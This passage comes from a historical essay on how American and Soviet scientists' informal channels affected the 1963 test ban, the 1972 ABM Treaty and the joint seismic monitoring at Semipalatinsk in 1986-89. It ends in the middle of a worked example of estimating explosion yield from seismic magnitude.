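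The Soviet Union had suspended testing before the conference, so the conference did not begin the easing of hostile measures. The two governments had also chosen the scientists and set their task. In that sense, the conference followed political decisions, and it then helped the political process along.

### How the consensus came apart

Before the moratorium took effect, the United States held a last series of underground tests. The new data suggested that explosions produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had believed. A 5-kiloton explosion therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are far more common. Reading first motion also required a signal three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice. The American government now thought that 200 to 1,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for 5-kiloton explosions, ten times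 the estimate in the experts' report. It presented these findings in Geneva in January 1959.

A theoretical result did still more damage. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed a test ban and asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the proposed controls. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a bomb set off inside a large enough cavity would send out a much weaker signal. The surrounding rock would flex and spring back without breaking, so less of the energy would escape as seismic waves, an effect called decoupling. By 1963 the estimate was that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 200 or more, which would make a 20-kiloton explosion look like one of 100 tons.

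Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had told the Conference of Experts that this could not be done. When he and the rest of the president's science advisory committee heard Latter's argument in January 1959, they immediately accepted it in general terms. Although Teller had looked for a loophole for political reasons, the one Latter described was real.

Until December 1959, the American government kept secret the theory that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear test, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. So for most of a year, Americans argued in public about the earthquake data while many of the worried experts were thinking about tests muffled by cavities.

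Haas expected technical surprises to make experts more influential. This one changed American policy, but it also made agreement harder. The experts had signed a joint report that gave firm numbers based on very little data, and when those numbers changed, the Soviet side could suspect a trick. According to one account, Eisenhower lost his temper at the news.

Later expert meetings went badly enough that by 1962 officials in Washington doubted whether scientists could stay out of politics at such meetings. When American scientists improved their detection methods that year, the United States sent them to Geneva to brief other delegations informally and said it did not want another joint technical group.

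The change of president in 1961 bears on Risse's argument that ideas influence policy only once a leader is receptive to them. John F. Kennedy ordered a new technical review of the test ban, and most of the scientists who conducted it had also advised Eisenhower. Jacobson and Stein judge that the new officials changed the American position more than the review did.

That position included an offer to let Soviet scientists examine the inside of the nuclear devices that the United States wanted to explode for seismic research. The Soviet Union suspected that these explosions would be weapons tests in disguise. Kennedy's negotiators did not ask for the same access in return. The offer was unusually revealing, but it achieved nothing. By then Moscow was demanding a veto over the control organisation, and it may already have decided to resume testing.

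### The black boxes

In early September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at the tenth Pugwash conference in London signed a proposal to break the deadlock over monitoring. They suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", on the territory of the nuclear powers. They wrote that the records would supply enough objective data that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

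A sealed box addressed an old objection from each side because it needed no resident foreigners and was hard to tamper with. The Soviet government feared that foreigners at control posts would spy. Western scientists did not want to rely on stations with only local staff, because someone could switch a few wires in a seismograph and make an explosion's first motion look like an earthquake's.

The proposal reached both governments within weeks. In November Soviet officials hinted that they might take it up, and American diplomats raised it with them in private talks in New York. On 3 December the Soviet delegation put it forward in Geneva, and a week later it named three sites. It also agreed to let foreigners help deliver and replace the boxes, the first time in a year that Moscow had accepted any foreign presence on its soil in connection with a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader,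 traced the boxes to the Pugwash meeting in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, though he thought English scientists had proposed them. Kennedy corrected him and added that none of the three American signatories was a seismologist or spoke for the government.

By the end of January 1963 the two sides had agreed on three sites in each country and exchanged data on background noise there. But the Americans wanted at least seven boxes in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would not accept more than three. Soviet negotiators also argued at first that the boxes made inspections unnecessary, while American negotiators held that the boxes could only reduce the number of inspections.

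So the scientists' private proposal for black boxes did reach political leaders. Three months later, it appeared in a letter from one superpower's leader to the other's, which is very rare for such proposals. But the boxes were meant for a ban on all tests, and that ban failed.

### Three inspections or eight

By the autumn of 1962 the main dispute was over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

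| Date | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| October 1962 | None (since November 1961) | At least 12 |
| November 1962 | None | 8 to 10 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |

In late October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met privately in Washington with Fedorov, a friend from Pugwash. Wiesner wanted to restart the talks, and told Fedorov he was confident the United States would lower its demand for inspections if Moscow again accepted a small number. Jacobson and Stein write that Wiesner did not mean to suggest a figure as low as three or four. Soviet delegates, however, later said he had told Fedorov that two or three inspections would open the way to a treaty.

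The other disputed conversation took place between diplomats on 30 October, when Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to Khrushchev, Dean said that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Some American scientists at the London Pugwash conference had also said privately that the West would probably be satisfied with very few inspections.

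Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had taken this information to his Council of Ministers and persuaded it to offer three inspections. When the Americans kept asking for eight to ten, he felt betrayed. He said he could not go back for another concession because his critics at home and in China would say the West would only raise its demands again. The talks broke down on 31 January 1963.

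If Khrushchev's account is true, the private talks did harm, because false reassurance, some of it from scientists, affected a head of government's decision and left him less able to compromise. American delegates denied the Soviet version of Dean's conversation but never that of Wiesner's, and some American officials conceded that Moscow might have "honestly misunderstood" the talks. Wiesner was both an old Pugwash acquaintance and the president's adviser, so Fedorov had no good way of telling a personal hope from an official offer. Informality usually helps people speak freely, but here it meant there was no agreed record of what they had said.

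There are reasons not to overstate the charge. Khrushchev had an interest in blaming the Americans, and his story comes from one interview. The Soviet Union had already offered three inspections in 1960, so the figure did not come from Wiesner. Dean's meeting, which was ordinary diplomacy, may have misled Moscow just as much. The misunderstanding also produced the best Soviet offer in more than a year, and without it Khrushchev might have offered no inspections at all.

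It is also unclear whether plainer speaking would have led to a treaty. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West accepted their number of inspections. In Washington, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was reportedly willing to settle for six and Wiesner thought five would be safe, but Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, told other delegations that the Senate would not approve a treaty with only three. Wiesner's conversation probably made a difficult negotiation more bitter, but the evidence does not show that it prevented a complete test ban.

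### Why underground tests stayed legal

A ban that left out underground tests avoided the dispute over control posts, black boxes and inspectors, because each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from outside the other's territory. Technical doubts remained about detecting underground tests. In March 1963 Carl Romney, an American government seismologist, told Congress that the monitoring system then on offer would generally miss explosions below 1 kiloton in granite and below 20 kilotons in loose sediment, even if nobody tried to muffle them. Nobody had yet rehearsed an on-site inspection in the field.

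Under the limited ban, the two countries also gave up little that their generals wanted. In 1962 they set off more nuclear explosions than in any earlier year, and both were approaching the theoretical limits of what they could learn from atmospheric tests. They could keep developing weapons by testing underground. This fits Gray's expectation that rivals will agree on matters of small military importance, although ending most fallout was a real gain for everyone else.

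Governments had also proposed the treaty's basic terms before the Pugwash scientists met in London. Eisenhower suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. Brazil revived the idea of a partial ban in July 1962, and the other neutral members of the disarmament committee in Geneva came to support it. On 27 August, about a week before the London meeting, the United States and Britain put forward a draft treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the same three places as the final agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the draft, but by the following summer Khrushchev had become willing to accept a ban on these terms, and he said so in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text before the end of the month.

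Several things could explain that change, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In their letters at the end of the crisis, both leaders said they hoped to settle the test ban. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts considered the crisis an important cause of the new Soviet policy, perhaps the most important. But it cannot fully explain the change, because the talks held three months later, in January 1963, failed. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was another cause. It was becoming an open break in July 1963, so he had less reason to avoid an agreement with the West that Beijing opposed.

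Public alarm about fallout had put pressure on governments for longer. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and gives the 1963 treaty as an example. The alarm helps to explain the 1958 moratorium. It is also consistent with the treaty being a partial ban, which stopped the tests that people feared most. Public pressure was not strong enough to stop testing altogether. In November 1962 the UN General Assembly voted 75 to none, with the nuclear powers abstaining, to call for an end to all tests by 1 January 1963, but the United States resumed underground tests that February.

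Scientists also contributed to the alarm, since the 1955 manifesto had warned of fallout. But they did so by influencing public opinion, which did not require anyone to meet a Soviet colleague.

### Who claims the credit

British Pugwash writes that the London meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing of the test ban treaty. It dates the signing to October 1963, which is when the treaty took effect. It also writes that links between American and Soviet members served as an unofficial channel during the Cuban missile crisis, but it does not identify any message sent through it. Underwood (2009) goes further in *Joseph Rotblat*, calling Pugwash "instrumental" in achieving the treaty and giving Rotblat particular credit.

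The historian Paul Rubinson wrote *Pugwash literature review* (2019) for a project on the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky, whose organisation funded the project, thought the review made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics, though he said he had not examined a detailed case for this impact. The review cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences directly. It also explains that any verdict is difficult because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and Pugwash kept no institutional archive.

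Testimony from officials is not always independent, since some, like Wiesner, had attended Pugwash conferences. Praise from politicians is even weaker evidence of its influence. According to Kraft and colleagues, messages of support from heads of state became part of the conferences' opening ceremony in the 1960s. These messages suggest that governments found Pugwash respectable, but not that they followed its recommendations.

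Academic historians differ in how much they emphasise Pugwash's influence. Kraft and Sachse cite Kai-Henrik Barth, who in 2006 credited Pugwash with generating ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the 1963 treaty. Kraft and Sachse say that historians still only partly understand its international activities. *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a recent book on the organisation, describes its "modest impact on world politics" but acknowledges significant achievements in the Cold War.

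Some of this disagreement comes from treating "the test ban" as one decision. Pugwash cooperation came before the thaw of 1963. Its members had met for years, and six of them had jointly proposed the black boxes before the missile crisis. Their proposal also reached governments. But the treaty that governments signed contained no black boxes and closely followed a draft from before the London meeting. Khrushchev would probably have accepted that draft in July 1963, for reasons of his own, even if the six scientists had never met.

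A more defensible claim is that Pugwash kept a complete test ban under discussion and got officials on both sides used to the idea of seismometers on Soviet soil. Historians would have to show this from what officials wrote and said at the time, and much of the Soviet evidence is missing. Seismometers were certainly still needed after the 1963 negotiations failed to produce a complete ban. Underground tests remained legal, and anyone who wanted to ban them had to show that seismologists could detect them. In 1986, American scientists took seismometers to the Soviet Union to try to show this.

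## Archival histories of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1964 to 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow. It limited interceptors, which are weapons for destroying incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could defend only its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so neither could protect its whole territory. American scientists had urged limits on missile defences in talks with Soviet colleagues since 1964, when the Soviet side rejected the idea outright. Some historians and scientists give the talks part of the credit for the Soviet government's acceptance of strict limits eight years later.

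### Why a defence can be dangerous

The American scientists argued that neither nuclear power would attack the other as long as each could strike back afterwards. They said that missile defences weakened this ability to retaliate, although a weapon that only shoots down other weapons seems harmless.

Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 80 per cent of the other's warheads on the ground. The victim has 200 left to fire back. One state then builds 150 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead.

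| Interceptors of the defended state | Warheads of its rival | Warheads that land on the defended state if it strikes first | Warheads that land on it if the rival strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 50 | 850 |
| 150 | 1,750 | 200 | 1,600 |

The interceptors stop only 15 per cent of a full attack but 75 per cent of a weakened retaliation. The defended state therefore has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to do the same. The rival can also build more warheads. Since only a fifth of them would survive an attack, it needs 750 new ones to offset the 150 interceptors. The defended state has then paid for a defence, but up to 1,600 warheads could get through in a full attack, instead of 1,000 before.

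Real interceptors were much less reliable than these, but the other side's planners could not assume they would fail. The Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon, wrote in its *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) that the United States was speeding up work on devices to help its missiles get past Soviet defences. The United States was also developing missiles with several warheads each, partly for the same purpose. Jack Ruina, an American engineer, later warned Soviet colleagues that such missiles could do more damage than single-warhead missiles and might look like first-strike weapons.

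Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet aerospace engineer, replied that designers would go on improving the range and accuracy of missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he conceded that defences could affect the number of missiles. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, thought that if both sides gave up all their nuclear weapons, defences might be useful as insurance against a few hidden ones. He thought defences would be most dangerous when arsenals were small. In the example above, if each side had only 200 warheads, 40 would survive a first strike and the interceptors could stop them all.

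### Several messengers with one idea

American officials raised the idea of limiting missile defences with Moscow at least as early as American scientists did. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch that both countries could renounce large missile defences. Foster estimated that such a system would cost $15 billion to $20 billion or more, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, as quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). At the end of that month American scientists brought up missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India.

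Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had served on the president's science advisory committee, ran a smaller and more private channel. His Soviet-American Disarmament Study group used Ford Foundation money to bring Soviet scientists to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for two weeks of unrecorded talks in June 1964, according to the archive guide of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee, secured Soviet cooperation. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista cites two American scientists who met Millionshchikov several times in 1964. They thought he had been deeply sceptical of their argument in January and had become more sympathetic by the end of the year.

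The Soviet foreign ministry kept track of these conversations. Timerbaev (2023), a Soviet diplomat at the time, recalls that American appeals reached Moscow from early 1964 through Dobrynin, through a deputy foreign minister and through Soviet scientists in the Pugwash movement. His superior told him to collect them all. This is good evidence that what American scientists told Soviet colleagues reached officials. But the scientists' appeals went into the same collection as Foster's, so nobody can now tell which of them had an effect.

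The archive guide lists a follow-up meeting in Moscow in March 1965, but Doty later regretted that the two sides had not kept in close touch for most of the next three years.

### Kosygin's objections

In February 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, discussed missile defences in London with Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, and George Brown, his foreign secretary. British diplomats let the Americans take notes from their record, which survives in *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified papers. Kosygin called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. But he said he fully understood that defences were very expensive and that one side's defences would prompt the other to build new offensive weapons.

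So by early 1967 the premier knew the arms-race half of the argument but still supported missile defences. He may have learned the argument from Soviet scientists, from Dobrynin or from American speeches.

Kosygin made the same argument to the American president, Lyndon Johnson, at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. Over lunch, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained to a "bemused Kosygin" why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). An American summary by Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, makes the disagreement look narrower. Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the arms race, but said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara answered that he had meant both. Kosygin also wanted to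 deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

Dobrynin was more encouraging in private. In August he told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, that opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that diplomats found hard to dispute. Thompson reported in a letter, now in the National Security Archive (1967), that by opponents Dobrynin clearly meant the Soviet military, and that he had hinted at a long debate inside the government. A Soviet scientist who could answer the generals on technical points would have been useful to anyone in that debate who wanted an agreement.

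### Three days in Moscow

Doty's group finally met Millionshchikov's in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. In October, Doty (1967) had written to McNamara that Kosygin had reportedly approved the visit. His Soviet contacts expected official talks to wait until after the 1968 American election but said scientists could start immediately. Doty added that his group could not be sure how closely its channel was connected to decision-makers in Moscow.

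His own connections were clearer. American officials briefed the group that December. Most of the government's Soviet specialists told the group the best result would be to bring Moscow to official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). The visit was formally private, but both governments had approved its purpose.

The American party included Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet side included Georgii Arbatov, later an adviser to Gorbachev, and Alexander Shchukin, a deputy chief of the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among the observers a first deputy defence minister, the general responsible for arms control at the General Staff and a KGB colonel. These officials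 could hear the American case directly, without relying on the scientists' reports.

The American minutes, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, show how far the two sides were from agreement. Millionshchikov recalled that Ruina had proposed a ban on missile defences in 1964 and that the Soviet side had not thought it worth analysing. Given the destruction of the Second World War, he said, the proposal was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves". He welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he described as a change in their views, not his. He also called the talks "purely academic" and said that the questions under discussion were not ready for governments.

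This fits poorly with the story that American colleagues had won Millionshchikov over in 1964. He may have been guarded because of who was listening. But he could also have accepted that defences fed the arms race while still refusing to limit them on their own, as Kosygin did in London. The agenda he proposed supports that reading, since it included ways to reduce missile defences and keep them "thin", meaning small enough to leave the other side able to retaliate.

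Shchukin objected that a defence too thin to upset the balance would be a "cobweb", useless against an attack. Doty suggested giving both countries the same small number of interceptors and radars, which is roughly what the 1972 treaty did. The resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the treaty, because equal numbers are an obvious compromise and nobody has traced the treaty's limits to his remark. The scientists left with an agreed list of questions for further study but no joint proposal.

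### How the Soviet position changed

In June 1968 the Soviet government announced that it was ready for official talks on both offensive missiles and missile defences. It invaded Czechoslovakia that August, just before the two governments were to announce a date, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969. By the end of 1970 the two sides had almost exchanged positions. Soviet negotiators now wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, and the Americans insisted on limits to offensive missiles too. In May 1971 Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, and Dobrynin privately agreed that negotiators would concentrate on a treaty about defences and agree on some offensive limits at the same time.

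Soviet leaders had therefore moved from defending interceptors on moral grounds to seeking limits on them first. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists helped to persuade them. The Soviet Pugwash scientists had prestige and connections to the leaders, directly or through their superiors at the Academy. Political leaders noticed when a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defences at a conference in 1967. Soviet officials later justified limits with the strategic reasoning American scientists had been using, though possibly because they knew it would appeal to the Americans.

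Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, states more flatly that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who headed Soviet fusion research, helped persuade their government after the 1964 talks. Von Hippel is a physicist who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control. There is very little direct evidence that either man urged a leader to limit missile defences, though much of the Soviet record remains closed.

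Access to leaders is also weak evidence of influence. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that Wiesner attended a meeting on missile defences with Johnson, McNamara and the military chiefs. Wiesner opposed deployment, but in September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin defence.

The participants' later roles are better evidence of influence than the documents. Shchukin joined the Soviet SALT delegation and Kissinger directed American policy, after each had spent three days in 1967 hearing the other country's case. Still, both governments would have chosen them for other reasons, and Shchukin had argued against the American view.

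### Millionshchikov's own assessment

The most direct Soviet claim that Pugwash succeeded is in a September 1972 draft memorandum to the governing body of the Soviet Academy, reviewing fifteen years of the meetings. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, found it in Millionshchikov's papers. The memorandum credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says the meetings mattered because participants knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform" the parts of government that dealt with them.

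That explanation is valuable because it comes from an internal Soviet document written four months after the signing in Moscow. But Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash committee and was writing to the institution that supervised it, so he had good reason to present fifteen years of work as a success. His list also gives Pugwash too much credit, since the 1963 treaty left out the Pugwash scientists' black boxes.

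Millionshchikov's colleague Alexander Vinogradov, a geochemist, had been much less impressed, saying at the December 1967 meeting that not one Pugwash proposal had been carried out. Governments signed most of the agreements on Millionshchikov's list after that date, so the two statements flatly contradict each other only on the test ban. Vinogradov was trying to make his colleagues work harder, while Millionshchikov was reporting to his superiors, which may explain much of the difference.

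### Other reasons to sign

Kosygin complained in London about the high cost of missile defences. Foy Kohler, a senior American diplomat, told Doty's group that Kosygin was conscious of costs, but Kohler was less sure about Brezhnev and the military. The expense helps to explain why Soviet leaders wanted some agreement, but not why they kept building the system around Moscow for years after they knew the price.

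The poor performance of missile defences is a stronger explanation. In March 1967 the American ambassador to NATO told allies that the Soviet programme had made costly false starts (Cleveland, *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, 1967). A secret American memorandum, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), reports that the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm far larger Soviet defences than its intelligence agencies expected. American war plans also called for massive strikes on the defences, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If Soviet engineers had reached similar conclusions, their leaders could give up a nationwide system and lose almost nothing militarily.

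American deployment plans gave Moscow another reason to limit missile defences. Soviet leaders could value their own defences and still fear that American ones would work better. The timing fits, because the Soviet announcement of June 1968 came within days of a Senate vote to fund the American system. A treaty on defences alone would have stopped that system while letting the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles continue, which may be why Soviet negotiators came to prefer one.

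That build-up mattered too. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (Bill Downs CBS, 2016) reprints a 1968 broadcast in which an American reporter argued that Soviet generals would never have approved arms talks unless they felt equal to the United States. Parity made limits in general easier to accept, but it does not explain why the strictest ones applied to defences.

The private talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin explain how the two governments reached their bargain better than they explain why the Soviet government wanted it. In July 1969 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent a report of one of these conversations to the whole Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The report survives as *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR to the USA* (Dobrynin, 1969). Historians have no comparable record of a scientist's advice on missile defences reaching the Politburo.

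### Was détente already under way?

The scientists' channel predated the détente of 1969 to 1972, and their 1964 meetings took place more than five years before official talks opened. The US State Department's history describes relations as close to frozen on the Soviet side for much of the two years after 1965, and its documents from the period of the scientists' December 1967 meeting in Moscow appear under the heading *Relations on “Dead Center,” July 1967–June 1968*. But the scientists began their talks in the warmer months after the 1963 test ban, and their contact faded when relations worsened. By the time they met in Moscow, Kosygin had already told Johnson that he was prepared to discuss missile defences, and had reportedly approved the scientists' meeting.

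The channel therefore passes the order test if exchanging arguments counts as safety cooperation. That is a generous definition, since the two sides produced no joint plan. The channel partly passes the transmission test, because Soviet officials collected the scientists' reports and sat in on their talks, but no document connects the reports or talks to the decision to limit defences.

Whether there would have been a treaty without the scientists depends mostly on what Soviet advisers believed about their own interceptors. If they all thought the technology hopeless, leaders eager for an agreement could have traded it away without accepting any theory about stability. If some still had hopes for it, as Evangelista believes, the scientists' warnings could have been decisive. The available evidence does not settle which was the case. Even in the second case, American negotiators would have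 made the same argument to Soviet officials from 1969, as Foster and McNamara had done earlier. The scientists probably made that argument more familiar and more credible in Moscow, and may have made the treaty easier to reach. The claim that there would have been no treaty without them is much less plausible.

Some advocates of Track II diplomacy have nevertheless offered the case to philanthropists as proof that such talks can have very large effects. They rate the evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' views as strong, but find only "weak positive evidence" that the scientists changed their government's. They also find no sign that the meetings produced a new idea, because the Americans arrived with theirs already worked out. Critics object that a case picked for its success shows how influence might work but not how often it does, an objection that could also be made to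 Rüland's Cuban study. The advocates answer that a few great successes may account for most of the good from such talks, so it makes sense to study the most promising one. But a funder would still need to know whether one channel in five or one in two hundred does as well.

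## Joint field measurements in the last years of the Cold War, 1986 to 1989

For nearly thirty years, American and Soviet scientists had mostly talked, first about test bans and then about missile defences. In July 1986 they began taking measurements together near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. The American partner was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, and the Soviet partner was the Academy of Sciences. Because fieldwork needs contracts, visas and permits, its dates and the officials who allowed it are easier to identify than those for the talks that preceded the ABM Treaty.

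### How a private group reached the test site

The people behind the project met when relations were very bad. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences based partly in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, then formed a committee of scientists, which wrote to ask American colleagues whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists, chaired by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, replied that it did. Its leaders visited Moscow in November 1983, the month Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Von Hippel (2013) writes that the Americans did not know Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising Party official.

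Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, and he offered to extend the halt if the United States joined it, but Reagan refused. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group could check that the Soviet Union was not testing.

By the following April von Hippel had found three candidates, and Velikhov invited them to a workshop in Moscow. Only one could go ahead, as von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) explain in *Citizen Scientist*. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, could not monitor a moratorium that Washington had not joined. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey was interested, but the Reagan administration would not let a government agency take part. That left the NRDC, whose physicist Thomas Cochran had independently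 been planning seismic stations around both countries' test sites.

On 28 May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, to set up three stations near each site. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks.

### Who gave permission

Before leaving for Moscow, DeWind and Cochran briefed senior State Department officials. The deputy secretary wrote back, reminding them of American policy but not opposing the trip, according to Cochran (2026) in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project. But the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from others in the executive branch, and the group got its export licence in little more than a week.

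In the best-known Soviet account, Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo strongly opposed letting foreigners in. When Gorbachev later suggested not proceeding, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Cochran adds that Velikhov never obtained all the permissions he needed.

The documents suggest a more orderly process. On 9 July, the day the seismologists established their first station, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. Its resolution, *On building seismic stations* (CPSU CC, 1986), accepted a memorandum that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials had written on 25 June. The leadership was therefore considering the matter before the Americans landed in Moscow in early July. Cochran (1987) said in his talk *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear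 Test Ban Verification Project* that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the day of the signing.

Velikhov pushed the project forward. The team reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not yet go to Kazakhstan. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research", which removed one official objection. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the Soviet military strongly opposed the experiment. Velikhov probably could not have overcome that opposition if Gorbachev had firmly sided with the generals.

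The Central Committee also told its propaganda department to publicise the project through an interview in Pravda and a television report from a seismic station. One of the American seismologists had told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC San Diego Seismologists*, that the Soviets probably had reasons "other than just scientific", but that he could still do valuable experiments.

### What the stations could detect

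The seismologists chose granite outcrops at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, about 200 kilometres from the test site. They began with portable instruments on the surface and in 1987 installed more sensitive ones in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less background noise.

Explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do, so these waves help scientists tell the two apart. But they fade with distance, which is one reason to put stations inside the country being monitored. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording that a seismic array in Norway had made in 1979. At 1.2 to 3.2 cycles per second, a large earthquake near the Aleutian Islands hid a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan. At 3.2 to 5.2 cycles per second, the earthquake's signal was much weaker and the explosion stood out. The recording was evidence against the claim that the Soviet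 Union could hide a bomb test by waiting for an earthquake.

In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to check the instruments, and the stations recorded them clearly. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian history of the Soviet-American monitoring project, conclude that three stations at such distances could detect and locate explosions of about 10 tons. They also report that muffling explosions in underground cavities, a method that had badly damaged the test ban talks in 1959, worked less well than theory predicted. In theory, a cavity would weaken the signal about 200 times. An American test in a salt cavity in 1966 weakened it about 60 times at low frequencies and less at high ones, and a larger Soviet test in 1976 weakened it about 30 times.

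Muffling was still a problem for a treaty. Cochran cites a calculation that verifying a 1-kiloton limit against muffled tests would take 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 elsewhere. The three stations in Kazakhstan were a demonstration and could not monitor a secret site a thousand kilometres away.

The stations were also severely restricted because they could not run during Soviet tests. After the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, a military officer flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. Restarting them was slow, so in the first weeks they were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did not defeat the purpose, which was to show that seismologists could catch secret tests. His argument was reasonable, since under a complete ban a request to switch off the instruments would reveal the test. But the shutdowns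 kept the stations from directly measuring the size of Soviet tests, which was the subject of the dispute between Washington and Moscow.

### How a magnitude becomes a yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing bombs above 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing it, although the US Senate had not approved it. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces these accusations mainly to a mistake about geology.

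Seismologists estimated yield, the energy an explosion releases, in two steps. They first calculated a magnitude from P waves, the fastest seismic waves:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle of that wave, and C corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield by comparing it with past explosions of known size:

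m = a + b log q + bias

Here q is the yield in kilotons, a and b are constants, and the bias is a correction for the rock under the test site. American analysts had fitted a and b to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is cooler and weakens the waves much less. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, an explosion there produces waves more than twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada does.

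The American values of a and b were secret, but round numbers show the effect. Suppose a is 4, b is 0.8 and Kazakh waves are exactly twice as large, which adds log 2, or 0.30, to the magnitude. A legal test of 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of 4 + 0.8 × 2.18 + 0.30, or 6.04. An analyst who knows only the magnitude has to work backwards:

q = 10^((m − a − bias)/b)

| Bias the analyst assumes | Estimated yield of the 150-kiloton test |
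|---|---|
| 0 | About 360 kilotons |
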